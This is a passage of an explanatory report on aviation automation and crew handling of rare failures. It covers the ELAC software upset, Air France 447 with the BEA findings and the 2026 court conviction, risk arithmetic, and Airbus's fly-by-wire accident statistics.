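Whichever kind of particle was responsible, if any was, the software should have coped. SIDC cites an estimate that the storm's peak could have caused 60 memory errors per hour in each gigabyte. Suppose a flight computer has one megabyte of exposed memory, an invented figure, and that errors are a tenth as common on an ordinary day. That gives

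60 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 = 0.006 errors per hour,

or one about every 170 hours. With 3,000 such aircraft in the air and one such computer on each, the fleet would have about 18 errors every hour. Almost all of them must do no harm.

Daniels (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experience in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. He helped write the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which kept three copies of every critical value so it could detect and restore a corrupted one. He is surprised that L104 led to an upset so soon after its release, and takes this as a sign that particle strikes are fairly common and that most designs withstand them. He suggests, explicitly as a guess, that L104 added a function that the other computing channels didn't cross-check.

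Responsibility for the software is also in dispute. Thales, which makes the ELAC, said the computer met Airbus's specification and denied responsibility for the faulty software, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*.

The official findings are more tentative than the headlines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released its preliminary report in January 2026. According to the copy republished by the independent website NTSB Reports, *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), Airbus had identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. Investigators examined the ELACs at Thales and sent other components to their makers for testing. The investigation remains open. In its July 2026 directive, EASA also calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation, although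 Airbus's alert to airlines had referred to solar flares.

Writers have often compared the incident with Qantas 72, and some have misreported the earlier case. The Australian investigators, the ATSB, found too little evidence to tell whether a particle strike was involved. Astronomy's article treats the case as an example of a strike, while SIDC's page says the investigators called one extremely unlikely.

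### What separated recovery from loss

The four flights differed in several ways at once.

| Flight | Control law | What stopping the upset required | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Normal at the first dive | Pulling back, once the stick worked again | Fault lasted about 2 seconds | Landed, at least 119 injured |
| XL Airways 888T | Normal, then direct | Pushing forward and trimming by hand | About a minute | All 7 died |
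| AirAsia 8501 | Alternate | Levelling the wings, then lowering the nose with one pilot in control | Minutes | All 162 died |
| JetBlue 1230 | Not published | Nothing from the pilots | 4–5 seconds | Landed, 22 injured |

A shortage of time alone doesn't explain the outcomes. XL Airways 888T was too low to leave much room for mistakes, but AirAsia 8501 stalled at around 38,000 feet. At the descent rate AOPA gives, 12,000 feet per minute, it would have taken about three minutes to reach the sea.

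The flights differed more clearly in how long the fault lasted. On the two that landed, the false command stopped within seconds and the aircraft again responded as usual. On the two that crashed, the protections did not come back, so the pilots had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour had changed. On XL Airways 888T, the usual stick movements were no longer enough, and on AirAsia 8501, a habit that was safe in normal law made the situation worse.

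Stall warnings add to the difficulty because they can be false, as on Qantas 72, or real, as on the two lost flights. The Qantas captain was right to disregard them, but a general rule of ignoring warnings when the instruments disagree could have been fatal on the other two flights. Always trusting the stall warning would have been wrong on Qantas 72. The captain had two steady sets of instruments and enough time to compare them with his own.

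The crews on the two lost flights also helped to create the emergencies. One deliberately slowed the aircraft at low altitude, and the other apparently cut power to a flight computer. The Qantas crew did neither, so the difference in outcomes does not measure how well each crew could handle a surprise.

In these cases, rarer initial faults did not lead to worse outcomes. Qantas 72 had the only known pitch-down of its kind, and the crew handled it well. The AirAsia crew was lost after a rudder warning that was almost routine. The two lost crews probably had little experience of flying without protections they normally relied on. That fits the argument that reliability weakens readiness, but two accidents can't show how much the lack of experience contributed.

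### Failures too fast for a pilot

At the worst moment of the Qantas dive, the recorder measured a vertical acceleration of −0.80 g. Someone without a seat belt would have accelerated towards the ceiling, relative to the cabin, at about 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, or 7.8 metres per second squared. If there was one metre of space above that person's head, the time to reach the ceiling at that acceleration was

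√(2 × 1 ÷ 7.8) ≈ 0.5 seconds.

The real time would have been somewhat longer, because the acceleration took a moment to build up. But the captain's stick had no effect for about two seconds, so even a perfect reaction could not have prevented most of the injuries. Seat belts could have prevented most of them. At least 60 seated passengers had theirs unfastened, and the ATSB found that injuries were much more common and more severe among people who weren't strapped in.

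The JetBlue pilots had slightly longer, but recognising an unexpected movement and deciding whether to override the autopilot could easily take a person four or five seconds. The autopilot was already engaged and could respond without identifying the cause. In EASA's worst case, the structure could fail before a pilot could do anything useful.

In failures like these, the crew's readiness makes little difference in the first few seconds. The remedy is to change the design, and Airbus changed the software after both incidents. Researchers studying whether pilots handle exceptions worse as those exceptions become rarer should exclude injuries from those first few seconds, because no pilot could have prevented them. They should still include the crew's later decisions, such as whether to divert and how to prepare for another dive.

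### Recoveries leave less of a record

The air data fault behind Qantas 72 occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of use. The first was in September 2006, on the same aircraft and with the same unit. Qantas 72 was the second, and the third was in December 2008, on another Qantas A330. Only Qantas 72 pitched down, injuring people on board. The ATSB report on that flight is nearly 300 pages long and covers the other two in an eight-page appendix.

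AirAsia's rudder fault shows how much studying only accidents can distort our view of how crews handle failures. The aircraft had 23 malfunctions in the year before the crash without an accident, but someone who studied only the crash would see one failure in one attempt. Investigators reconstructed the fatal flight second by second, but the public knows little about what the earlier crews did, or whether any considered pulling a circuit breaker.

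The JetBlue incident might also have attracted far less attention if everyone had been wearing a seat belt. The autopilot corrected the 100-foot drop, so the event could have ended up as only an entry in a maintenance log, and L104 might have stayed in service longer.

Airlines routinely collect flight data that could show how often aircraft drop into alternate or direct law and what crews do next. They seldom publish the data in enough detail to calculate the probability that a crew will mishandle the situation.

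## Air France 447: a rare failure examined minute by minute

The loss of Air France flight 447 is one of the few crashes in which the public can compare the lost aircraft with others that had the same fault and landed safely. The Airbus A330, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took 22 months to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down, but engineers could still read both flight recorders. In its final report, the BEA also examined earlier flights on which A330s and A340s had lost their speed readings in cruise.

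### The ten minutes before the failure

The flight was long enough to need three pilots, who took turns resting. As it neared the equator, a 32-year-old copilot was flying from the right seat and was worried about the belt of storms ahead. He wanted to climb above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to climb far. BEA found that the captain never answered this concern with a clear decision. The captain left for his rest at 2:01:58 (all times are UTC), just as the aircraft started to cross the belt, and gave no instructions for the crossing.

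A 37-year-old copilot took the captain's seat as the monitoring pilot. He had more than twice the other copilot's flying hours, and more than five times as many on this type of aircraft, but the captain had implicitly put the other man in charge. The older copilot gradually took the lead anyway. At about 2:08 he suggested going left, and the other copilot, who was flying, turned 12 degrees, probably to avoid clouds on the radar. The turbulence was light to moderate, and the autopilot handled it.

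### Four minutes and 23 seconds

Ice crystals then probably blocked all three speed probes within seconds of one another.

| Time | Aircraft | Speeds and warnings | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | At 35,000 feet, rolls right and changes to alternate law | Autopilot disconnects, left speed display drops from about 275 to 60 knots, two very short stall warnings follow | Pilot flying says "I have the controls", then pulls back and steers left |
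| 2:10:16 | Climbing, with the nose on its way to 11 degrees up | Speeds unreliable | Monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law |
| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 feet, still climbing | Left display correct again at 223 knots, standby display still wrong | Monitoring pilot has asked several times for a descent, and pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat |
| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 feet, still climbing | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | Pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back |
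| About 2:11:06 | Near its peak of about 38,000 feet | All three displays agree on 185 knots | Pilot flying keeps pulling back |
| 2:11:42 | About 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute | Speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops | Captain returns |
| 2:12:02 | Falling, engines throttled back to idle | No valid speeds | "I have no more displays", "we have no valid indications" |
| 2:13:32 | Nearing 10,000 feet | Stall warning comes and goes | Pilot flying calls out the altitude, and both pilots soon move their sticks at once |
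| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea | Ground-proximity warnings since 2:14:17 | |

A gust started the roll to the right. But when BEA simulated the flight up to 2:10:54, it found that the pilot's inputs had caused the later rolling and most of the climb. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have banked gradually and stayed close to its altitude.

After the long stall warning began, the horizontal stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The aircraft started to vibrate within about two seconds of the warning. By 2:10:57 the angle of attack was about 10 degrees. Airbus test pilots later found that the vibration at that angle was strong enough to deter a pilot from pulling back any further on the stick.

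The last recorded values show how deceptive the aircraft's attitude was. It was descending at 10,912 feet per minute, which is about 108 knots, and moving over the sea at 107 knots, so its path sloped down at about 45 degrees. The nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizon. Ignoring wind, the air was meeting the wings at an angle of about

45 + 16 = 61 degrees.

A pilot looking at the attitude display would have seen a nose-up aircraft, as in a climb. The A330 did not display the angle of attack.

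### What the displays showed

The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the standby display for most of the first minute. The recorder did not store the speed on the right display, in front of the pilot flying, but BEA worked out that it was correct by about 2:11:06. Ice had started the emergency, but the pilots then had more than half a minute of correct, matching speeds while the aircraft was stalling, with the stall warning sounding throughout. The speeds became invalid again at about 2:11:42, probably because the air was now striking the probes at a steep angle.

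A blocked speed probe also disturbs the altitude reading, because the computers calculate altitude from air pressure and use the aircraft's speed to correct that pressure. By 2:10:07 the altitude on the right display had dropped by about 330 feet, although the aircraft had not descended. The pilot flying may have pulled back partly to regain that height. He had also been talking about climbing since 1:35, so a climb may have felt like the safe choice. Both are guesses about what he was thinking, and neither explains why he raised the nose as far as 11 degrees.

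### What the crew had practised

| | Captain | Monitoring pilot | Pilot flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total flight hours | 10,988 | 6,547 | 2,936 |
| Hours on type | 1,747 | 4,479 | 807 |
| Landings in the previous 30 days | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A330 simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed | March 2008 | December 2008 | February 2009 |

All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed, the pilot flying only four months earlier. But the exercise was set shortly after take-off, in normal law and without any alarms. In it, all the speed sources gave the same wrong value, and pilots had to notice that it didn't fit the aircraft's attitude and thrust. Air France pilots told BEA that they knew what was expected of them and felt little or no surprise.

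On flight 447, the fault came at night and at 35,000 feet, with alarms, a series of messages and a change of control law. At that height and speed, the angle of attack is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the stall warning threshold, so a pilot who pulls back sharply can easily set off the warning. BEA could find no other training in unreliable airspeed that any of the three pilots had done in an A330 or A340 simulator. The captain had also practised it in an A320 simulator in 1997, in a session that included flight at 35,000 feet, but on the accident flight he returned to the cockpit only after the aircraft had stalled.

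The copilots had little more practice with stalls. Both had flown an A320 simulator in alternate law and felt buffeting, the shaking that comes before a stall. In his A320 training, the pilot flying had also learned to recognise and respond to an approaching stall. Air France didn't repeat these exercises when pilots moved to the A330, or in their regular refresher training. No pilot could have practised a full stall realistically, because the simulators had no data on how the aircraft behaved in one.

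According to an Airbus training manual, flight envelope protection made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. Bainbridge had argued the opposite, that the most reliable systems might need the most training. The manual is good evidence that reliability can weaken readiness, but in this case the weakness arose because the training programme never taught pilots the skill, not because they forgot it.

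### How other crews handled the same fault

The BEA studied 13 earlier flights, from five airlines, for which it had both crew reports and recorded data. All the aircraft were cruising between 34,000 and 39,000 feet. On every flight the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate, and the stall warning sounded on nine. One aircraft displayed a false speed continuously for three minutes and 20 seconds, almost seven times as long as the left display on flight 447 did.

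None of the 13 aircraft left its safe flight envelope. Most crews held the usual cruising attitude or descended to gain a margin, and unintended altitude changes stayed within about 1,000 feet. Five crews descended deliberately after a stall warning.

However, the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, then set a nose attitude and thrust known to be safe. Four crews didn't correctly identify what was wrong. In a wider comparison of 17 events, two of them from the first group, crews again rarely used the procedure, and many thought the stall warning made no sense.

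The procedure may have discouraged crews from using it. They had to carry out the first steps from memory only if the fault endangered the flight, and Airbus told Air France in 2008 that it did not do so in cruise. Some pilots also thought the procedure didn't apply because they took its title to mean that it was for uncertain cases, and they were certain that their speed readings were wrong.

None of these 13 crews stalled, but none used the correct procedure either, so the mishandling probability depends heavily on which of the two counts as good handling. Adding flight 447 gives one stall in 14 flights, or 7%, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 34%. The sample also isn't random, since BEA chose flights with good records and was looking for them because of the crash.

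In November 2003, an incident involving an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM more closely resembled the Air France accident. BEA left it out of the 13 because there was no crew report. When the autopilot disconnected at 36,000 feet, both pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose later reached 13 degrees up. But the crew responded to the stall warnings by pushing forward hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet during the four minutes of trouble. The first pull on flight 447 was therefore not unique, and the more important difference was how the pilots responded to the stall warning.

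The fault was presumably new to most of the other crews too. Its rarity could help explain why so few used the procedure, but rarity alone can't explain why only one of these aircraft stalled.

### Skill, diagnosis and surprise

The pilot flying handled the aircraft roughly at first, moving the stick from side to side almost to its limits. Alternate 2 law had changed how the aircraft responded in roll, and he had little practice flying it that way. But he stalled the aircraft by pulling back on the stick, and pitch control still worked much as it did in normal law.

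By 2:10:49 the pilot flying had the roll under control, the nose just over 6 degrees up and the angle of attack below 5 degrees, so he could evidently still control the aircraft's attitude. Poor judgement about which attitude was safe at that height explains the recordings better than a loss of hand-eye skill does.

He may still have been out of practice. He had made one landing in 30 days, while the long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' simulator study had averaged 3.4. An internal Air France review in 2006 had found weak flying skills among some long-haul pilots and some pilots trained from scratch for airline work. It also noted a marked loss of general aeronautical knowledge. But this pilot has no earlier test results to compare with his performance that night, so nobody can say how much skill he had lost.

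The crew recognised the original fault quickly. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot announced that they had lost the speeds. Neither pilot then started the right procedure. The central screen suggests actions for most failures, but the crew had to choose the procedure for unreliable airspeed themselves. The monitoring pilot instead read out the screen's messages in what BEA calls a disorganised manner.

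The Air France crew never diagnosed the stall, according to the BEA. In Casner and colleagues' 747 study, nearly all the pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. But those pilots were in a simulator and expected trouble, and they could feel the control column shake, while the A330's warning relies on sound and a light. The BEA cites research suggesting that busy people can fail to register an alarm, especially a rare one that conflicts with what they see. The recordings can't show whether the Air France crew failed to take in the warning or heard it and didn't believe it.

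Pilots had some reason to doubt the stall warning. An Airbus bulletin from 2004 listed an "undue stall warning" as a possible symptom of false speed readings. In November 2008, Air France told its A330 and A340 pilots about six recent losses of airspeed readings, and mentioned that crews had felt no approach to a stall even though the warning had sounded. Yet BEA could explain every warning in the 13 earlier events by a real rise in the angle of attack, usually in turbulence.

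Surprise could explain the first few seconds, when the aircraft rolled just as the autopilot disconnected and the pilot flying reacted too strongly. Startle is too brief to explain why he was still pulling back more than a minute later. Surprise could have lasted that long, because at 2:12:02 the two copilots still didn't seem to understand what was happening. But pilots who were no longer surprised and didn't know how to recognise a high-altitude stall might have behaved the same way.

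### Did the pilots think they were protected?

After 2:10:51 the pilot flying used full thrust and kept pulling back. He may have thought normal law's stall protection was still working, but that is only an inference from his actions. The monitoring pilot had mentioned the change to alternate law about half a minute earlier, so the pilot flying had a chance to know that the protection was gone.

The pilot's actions have other possible explanations. The stall procedure of the time called for full thrust and a lower angle of attack, and crews expected to lose very little height. He may have applied full thrust but, to save height, raised the angle of attack instead of lowering it.

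He may also have feared flying too fast. The BEA notes that pilots see excessive speed as a serious danger, partly because they learn about hazards that generally no longer affect modern aircraft. In December 2008, Airbus warned airlines that pilots could confuse a low-speed stall with the buffeting that some aircraft experience at high speed. Airbus didn't mention that its fly-by-wire aircraft don't have high-speed buffeting.

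On flight 447, a probe had just cleared and the speed reading had jumped, so the arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead may have shown a strong acceleration around the time of the long stall warning. By 2:12:02 the thrust levers were at idle, which would make sense if the pilots thought they were going too fast. But fear of excessive speed can't explain everything the crew did, because they had set full thrust at 2:10:51.

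Pilots have made a similar mistake in aircraft with no flight envelope protection to rely on. In 1974, ice blocked the speed probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 climbing out of New York, because the crew had not switched on the probe heaters. The displayed speed rose to over 400 knots, and an overspeed warning sounded, followed by the stall warning, which shakes the control column. The crew thought the shaking meant they were flying too fast, so they tried to slow down, and the aircraft stalled at about 24,800 feet. Misplaced trust in the protections may still have contributed to the loss of flight 447.

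### Misleading cues and separate side-sticks

The A330's stall warning depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to give a valid reading. To avoid false alarms, the designers had the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, which stops the warning. On flight 447, the warning stopped just after the captain came into the cockpit, when the angle of attack was over 40 degrees and the stall was getting worse.

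About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the stick forward. The angle of attack fell, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning started again. He could easily have concluded that pushing forward was causing the stall. The warning returned ten times. This flaw in the warning didn't cause the stall, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds, but it may have made recovery less likely.

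The false speeds also cut short the first two stall warnings. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on speed, and the false readings raised that threshold to about 10 degrees. With correct data, the warning would have continued until about 2:10:15 and sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. Instead, the crew heard it for 0.9 seconds and then 0.4 seconds, as the pilot flying was first pulling up.

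The flight director also gave poor guidance. Its bars disappeared when the computers rejected the airspeed readings, but because nobody had switched it off, they reappeared when two sources agreed. The bars were set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute from 2:10:26 to 2:10:36, and for 1,400 feet per minute from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, during most of the long stall warning. A pilot who followed them would have kept trying to climb. The recordings don't show whether the pilot flying was looking at them.

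The two side-sticks on an A330 are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The monitoring pilot could see on his instruments that the aircraft was climbing, and he asked for a descent. Later he may not have realised that his colleague was still pulling back. Linked controls might have made that obvious, but they don't guarantee a recovery. In 1996 a blocked probe gave the captain of a Birgenair Boeing 757 with linked control columns a false speed. The crew didn't recognise the shaking column as a sign of an imminent stall, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

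Poor coordination made it harder for the pilots to correct each other. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. The monitoring pilot also called the captain repeatedly while the aircraft was stalling. French rules did not require teamwork training specifically for two copilots flying without their captain. Fatigue may also have contributed. BEA couldn't establish how much the pilots had slept in Rio, but the voice recording contains no sign of drowsiness.

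### A known weakness in the probes

Airbus, Air France and the regulators all knew before the crash that ice could block the A330's speed probes. In 2001, after earlier problems, the French aviation authority ordered airlines to replace the aircraft's original probes. The aircraft that crashed had one of the approved replacements, a Thales model called the AA. In 2007 Airbus recommended a newer Thales model, the BA, but did not require it.

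The certification standard for icing covered supercooled water droplets at altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C, but not ice crystals at 35,000 feet. Airbus's own tests were stricter and included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet.

Air France pilots reported nine losses of airspeed on the airline's A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. After the crash, the airline searched its flight data and found six more that pilots hadn't reported as safety events, so its incident reports had covered 60% of the cases.

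In autumn 2008, Air France asked Airbus whether the BA probe would help. Airbus replied that the probe was unlikely to perform better in ice crystals. After new tests by Thales, Airbus changed its view in April 2009 and offered Air France a trial. The airline decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul Airbus fleet. The first new probes arrived on 26 May, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash.

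Airbus classed a sudden loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. At that level, Airbus didn't have to notify EASA of each event, and EASA decided in March 2009 not to make new probes compulsory. The classification assumed that airlines trained their crews in the unreliable airspeed procedure. That assumption is doubtful, because none of the crews on the 13 earlier flights seems to have used the procedure. Better probes might have prevented the accident, although Airbus had told Air France that no available solution could eliminate the risk of icing.

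### The acquittal and the conviction

In April 2023, a Paris criminal court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the judges thought the companies had made mistakes but found no proof that these had caused the crash. 24.hu's *Ítéletet hoztak a 228 ember, köztük 5 magyar halálával járó Air France-katasztrófa* (2026) also reports that the court could not establish a certain causal link. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal but later appealed against it.

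After an eight-week trial in autumn 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter on 21 May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum for the offence. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* notes that either company earns that much in a few minutes.

The two courts disagreed about causation. According to The Standard, presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", which the companies could have avoided if they had fully understood how serious the probe failures were. Newsit's *Ένοχες οι εταιρείες Air France και Airbus για το δυστύχημα του 2009* reports that her court faulted Air France for failing to train pilots for iced-up probes and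 to inform crews adequately, and Airbus for underestimating the failures and not warning airlines urgently. Both companies deny this and have blamed pilot error.

To decide what needed fixing, BEA's specialists had asked whether another crew in the same cockpit would have responded the same way. The earlier flights suggest that another crew would probably also have failed to use the procedure, which supports the court's criticism of the training. But another crew would probably not have stalled the aircraft, so any account of the causes should still include the pilots' actions. BEA's investigations do not assign legal responsibility.

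Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that there could be another full trial if the court finds fault with the conviction.

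## Whether greater reliability still lowers total risk

Crews may well handle a failure worse when it is rare. Flying can still become safer, because a rarer failure gives them fewer chances to handle it badly. Passengers care about the total risk, which is the chance that an exception occurs on their flight and the crew then mishandles it:

total risk = exception rate × mishandling probability.

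### Multiplying the two probabilities

In an invented example, exceptions occur once in 1,000 flights on an older aircraft, and crews mishandle 1% of them. On a newer aircraft, exceptions occur once in 100,000 flights, and crews who hardly ever see one mishandle 10%. The total risk falls from

1/1,000 × 1% = 1 in 100,000

to

1/100,000 × 10% = 1 in 1,000,000.

The newer aircraft is ten times safer, although its crews are ten times worse at handling an exception. In 10 million flights, crews of the older aircraft would meet 10,000 exceptions and mishandle 100, while crews of the newer one would meet 100 and mishandle 10. A researcher who looked only at how crews handle exceptions would see a decline and could miss the improvement in safety.

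Even if crews of the newer aircraft mishandled every exception, total risk would only return to 1 in 100,000 flights. Total risk can never be higher than the exception rate, so it must fall if the new exception rate is below the old total risk. After a smaller improvement, total risk could rise. If exceptions fell only to 1 in 5,000 flights, for example, total risk would be higher than before if crews mishandled more than 5% of them.

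Total risk rises only if the chance of mishandling an exception grows by a larger factor than the rate of exceptions falls. Lack of first-hand experience probably can't increase mishandling that much. When exceptions fall from one in 1,000 flights to one in 100,000, the share that are a pilot's first rises from about 10% to 95%. If pilots mishandle 10% of their first exceptions and 1% of later ones, the average chance of mishandling rises from 1.9% to about 9.6%, a factor of five. Exceptions become 100 times rarer, so total risk falls to about a twentieth of its earlier level.

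The tendency to miss rare signals is more worrying because it doesn't level off in the same way. The table shows the share of failures missed multiplied by how often failures occur, for an ideal observer in signal detection theory who treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Probability of failure | Share of failures missed | Missed failures per 100,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12% | 60 |
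| 0.1 | 1.1% | 110 |
| 0.01 | 6.6% | 66 |
| 0.001 | 23% | 23 |

As reliability improves, the number of missed failures rises and then falls, which fits Wiener and Curry's suspicion about equipment of intermediate reliability. But the number peaks when about one reading in ten signals a failure, and airliners are far more reliable than that. As failures become rarer than that, the observer misses fewer of them in total, even though the share missed keeps growing.

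### What could cancel the gain

The formula treats every mishandled exception as equally bad. If some do more harm than others, the expected harm per flight is

exception rate × mishandling probability × harm per mishandled exception.

Suppose a mishandled exception kills five people on average on the older aircraft and 100 on the newer one. The newer aircraft then has twice as many deaths per million flights as the older one (100 rather than 50), even though it has one accident rather than 10.

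Consequences could worsen like this if the automation handles the mild exceptions and leaves the severe ones to the pilots. Designers who trust the computers might also add to the harm by giving an aircraft a smaller tail to save weight, which would make it harder to fly when the computers fail. A software fault can also be present in thousands of aircraft at once, as L104 potentially was in 2025.

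The gain can also disappear if someone removes a backup because the system seems safe. If the older aircraft has a backup that rescues nine out of ten mishandled exceptions, its total risk falls to 1 in 1,000,000. The newer aircraft without that backup has the same total risk, despite being a hundred times more reliable.

Training is one such backup. Designers' confidence in the automation can lead to less of it, as the Airbus manual that dismissed training in recovery from unusual attitudes shows. The second pilot is another backup, and some proposals for smaller crews would remove that pilot for part of the flight.

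An airline that gives up a backup may not find out for years whether this was a mistake. An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year, with a total accident risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per flight, has about a 74% chance of going three years without an accident. If removing the backup doubles the risk, the chance is still about 55%. Three safe years are therefore only weak evidence that the backup was unnecessary, even if managers take them as proof.

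Rarity also weakens the financial case for training. On the older aircraft, training that halves the probability that a crew mishandles a failure prevents five accidents per million flights. On the newer one, it prevents half an accident per million flights, even though it lowers that probability by five percentage points instead of half a point. Crews of very reliable systems may have the most skill to gain, as Bainbridge's argument implies, but each improvement saves fewer lives. An airline that spends less on training for very rare failures isn't necessarily careless, unless those failures are also much deadlier.

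### The record of fly-by-wire airliners

Nobody publishes fleet-wide exception rates and mishandling probabilities, but accident counts give a rough idea of their product. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025*, published in February 2026, sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls with flight envelope protection. This generation includes Airbus's later models, the Boeing 777 and 787, and Embraer's E-Jets.

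Loss of control in flight caused 32% of fatal accidents over the past 20 years, more than any other cause. According to Airbus, the rate of such accidents is 91% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation aircraft. The fourth generation had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade.

To calculate the rate, one divides the number of fatal loss-of-control accidents by the number of flights in millions. The 91% compares averages over the whole period since 1958, which in practice means since each generation entered service. Airbus also gives averages for the ten years to 2025:

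| Accidents per million flights | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, loss of control | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fatal, all categories | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fatal, leaving out those that killed only people on the ground | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the zero. Fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025 and, as a rough estimate, 150 million over the decade. At the third generation's rate, they would have had

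150 × 0.06 = 9

fatal loss-of-control accidents. If nine is the expected number, the chance of having none is about 1 in 8,000. The true rate isn't zero, of course. A record of no accidents in 150 million flights is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.02 per million, or one in 50 million flights, which would still be only a third of the older generation's.

The choice of decade makes the newer aircraft look slightly safer because it starts in 2016, a year after the crash of AirAsia 8501 and more than six years after that of Air France 447.

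Airbus's definitions matter more. It counts only flights that carry paying passengers, cargo or mail. This excludes ferry, maintenance and acceptance flights, and so leaves out XL Airways 888T, one of the clearest cases of a crew losing control after flight envelope protection failed. Airbus also doesn't classify an accident as loss of control if its main cause was the failure of a system or component. That suits an analysis of flying technique, but the rare cases in which crews must take over often begin with a failed component, so some accidents in which a fault overwhelmed the crew could be in a different category.

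An accident caused by a failed system counts towards the total whichever category Airbus puts it in, which limits how much the classification could matter. The fourth generation's total fatal rate is 71% lower. Airbus left out a Boeing 787 that crashed shortly after take-off in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would add about 0.007 per million flights to the fourth generation's rate, too little to change the comparison.

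### What else differs between the generations

Airbus has a commercial interest in this result. Its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, and it defined the generations. The third generation includes all the later Boeing 737s, even the recent 737 MAX, as well as regional jets and older freighters. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology, but it presents the lower rate of loss of control as a benefit of fly-by-wire.

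Airlines that fly the newest aircraft may also have more money for maintenance and training, while older aircraft often go to smaller airlines or cargo operators. The three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 show how such differences can affect the figures. A CRJ-700 regional jet collided with a military helicopter, a Boeing 747-400 freighter veered off a runway and killed two people in a ground vehicle, and an MD-11 freighter crashed on take-off. All three were third-generation aircraft, but envelope protection would probably not have prevented the helicopter collision or kept the 747 on the runway.

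Aircraft age distorts the count of destroyed aircraft. Airbus includes any aircraft that is not worth repairing, and old aircraft are worth less, so an airline may scrap an old aircraft after damage it would repair on a new one. The count of fatal accidents doesn't have this problem.

The lifetime averages behind the 91% also cover different years. The third generation's average includes most of the 1980s, when training in crew teamwork was still becoming standard. Comparing both generations over the same ten years removes this difference, and the newer aircraft are still much safer.

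One way to estimate the effect of these other differences is to look at accidents that envelope protection does little to prevent. Fourth-generation aircraft have a 60% lower rate of fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway. Suppose that newer airframes, richer airlines and better training explain that whole reduction, and that they reduce loss of control equally. They would leave the fourth generation with 40% of the third generation's rate. The actual figure is 9%, and

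9 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.23,

so the rate is still about 77% lower than those differences alone would predict.

This estimate is very rough. Airbus attributes part of the improvement in runway excursions to systems that manage the aircraft's energy. If Airbus is right, the calculation allows too much for the other differences. But good training might prevent more losses of control than runway excursions, in which case the calculation allows too little. Envelope protection probably deserves a large part of the credit, but nobody can work out its exact share from these figures.

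The record is strong evidence that fly-by-wire airliners lose control less often per flight, but almost no evidence of how well their crews handle exceptions. If dangerous exceptions were rare enough, crews could mishandle half of them and still produce this record. The rate also counts Air France 447 the same as an accident that kills one person, so it can't show whether accidents have become deadlier.

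### Doing more of the work

Fourth-generation aircraft are both more reliable and more automated than third-generation ones. Their computers limit what the pilot can command and move the control surfaces accordingly. The degree of automation is separate from reliability. An alarm that never fails is very reliable but has a low degree of automation, while an error-prone robot surgeon would be highly automated but unreliable.

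Researchers often divide automation into four stages. In a hospital, for example, a machine can flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the drug through a pump. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few experiments had reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one, treating results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. It is positive if a measure tended to rise with the degree of automation and negative if it tended to fall.

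| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
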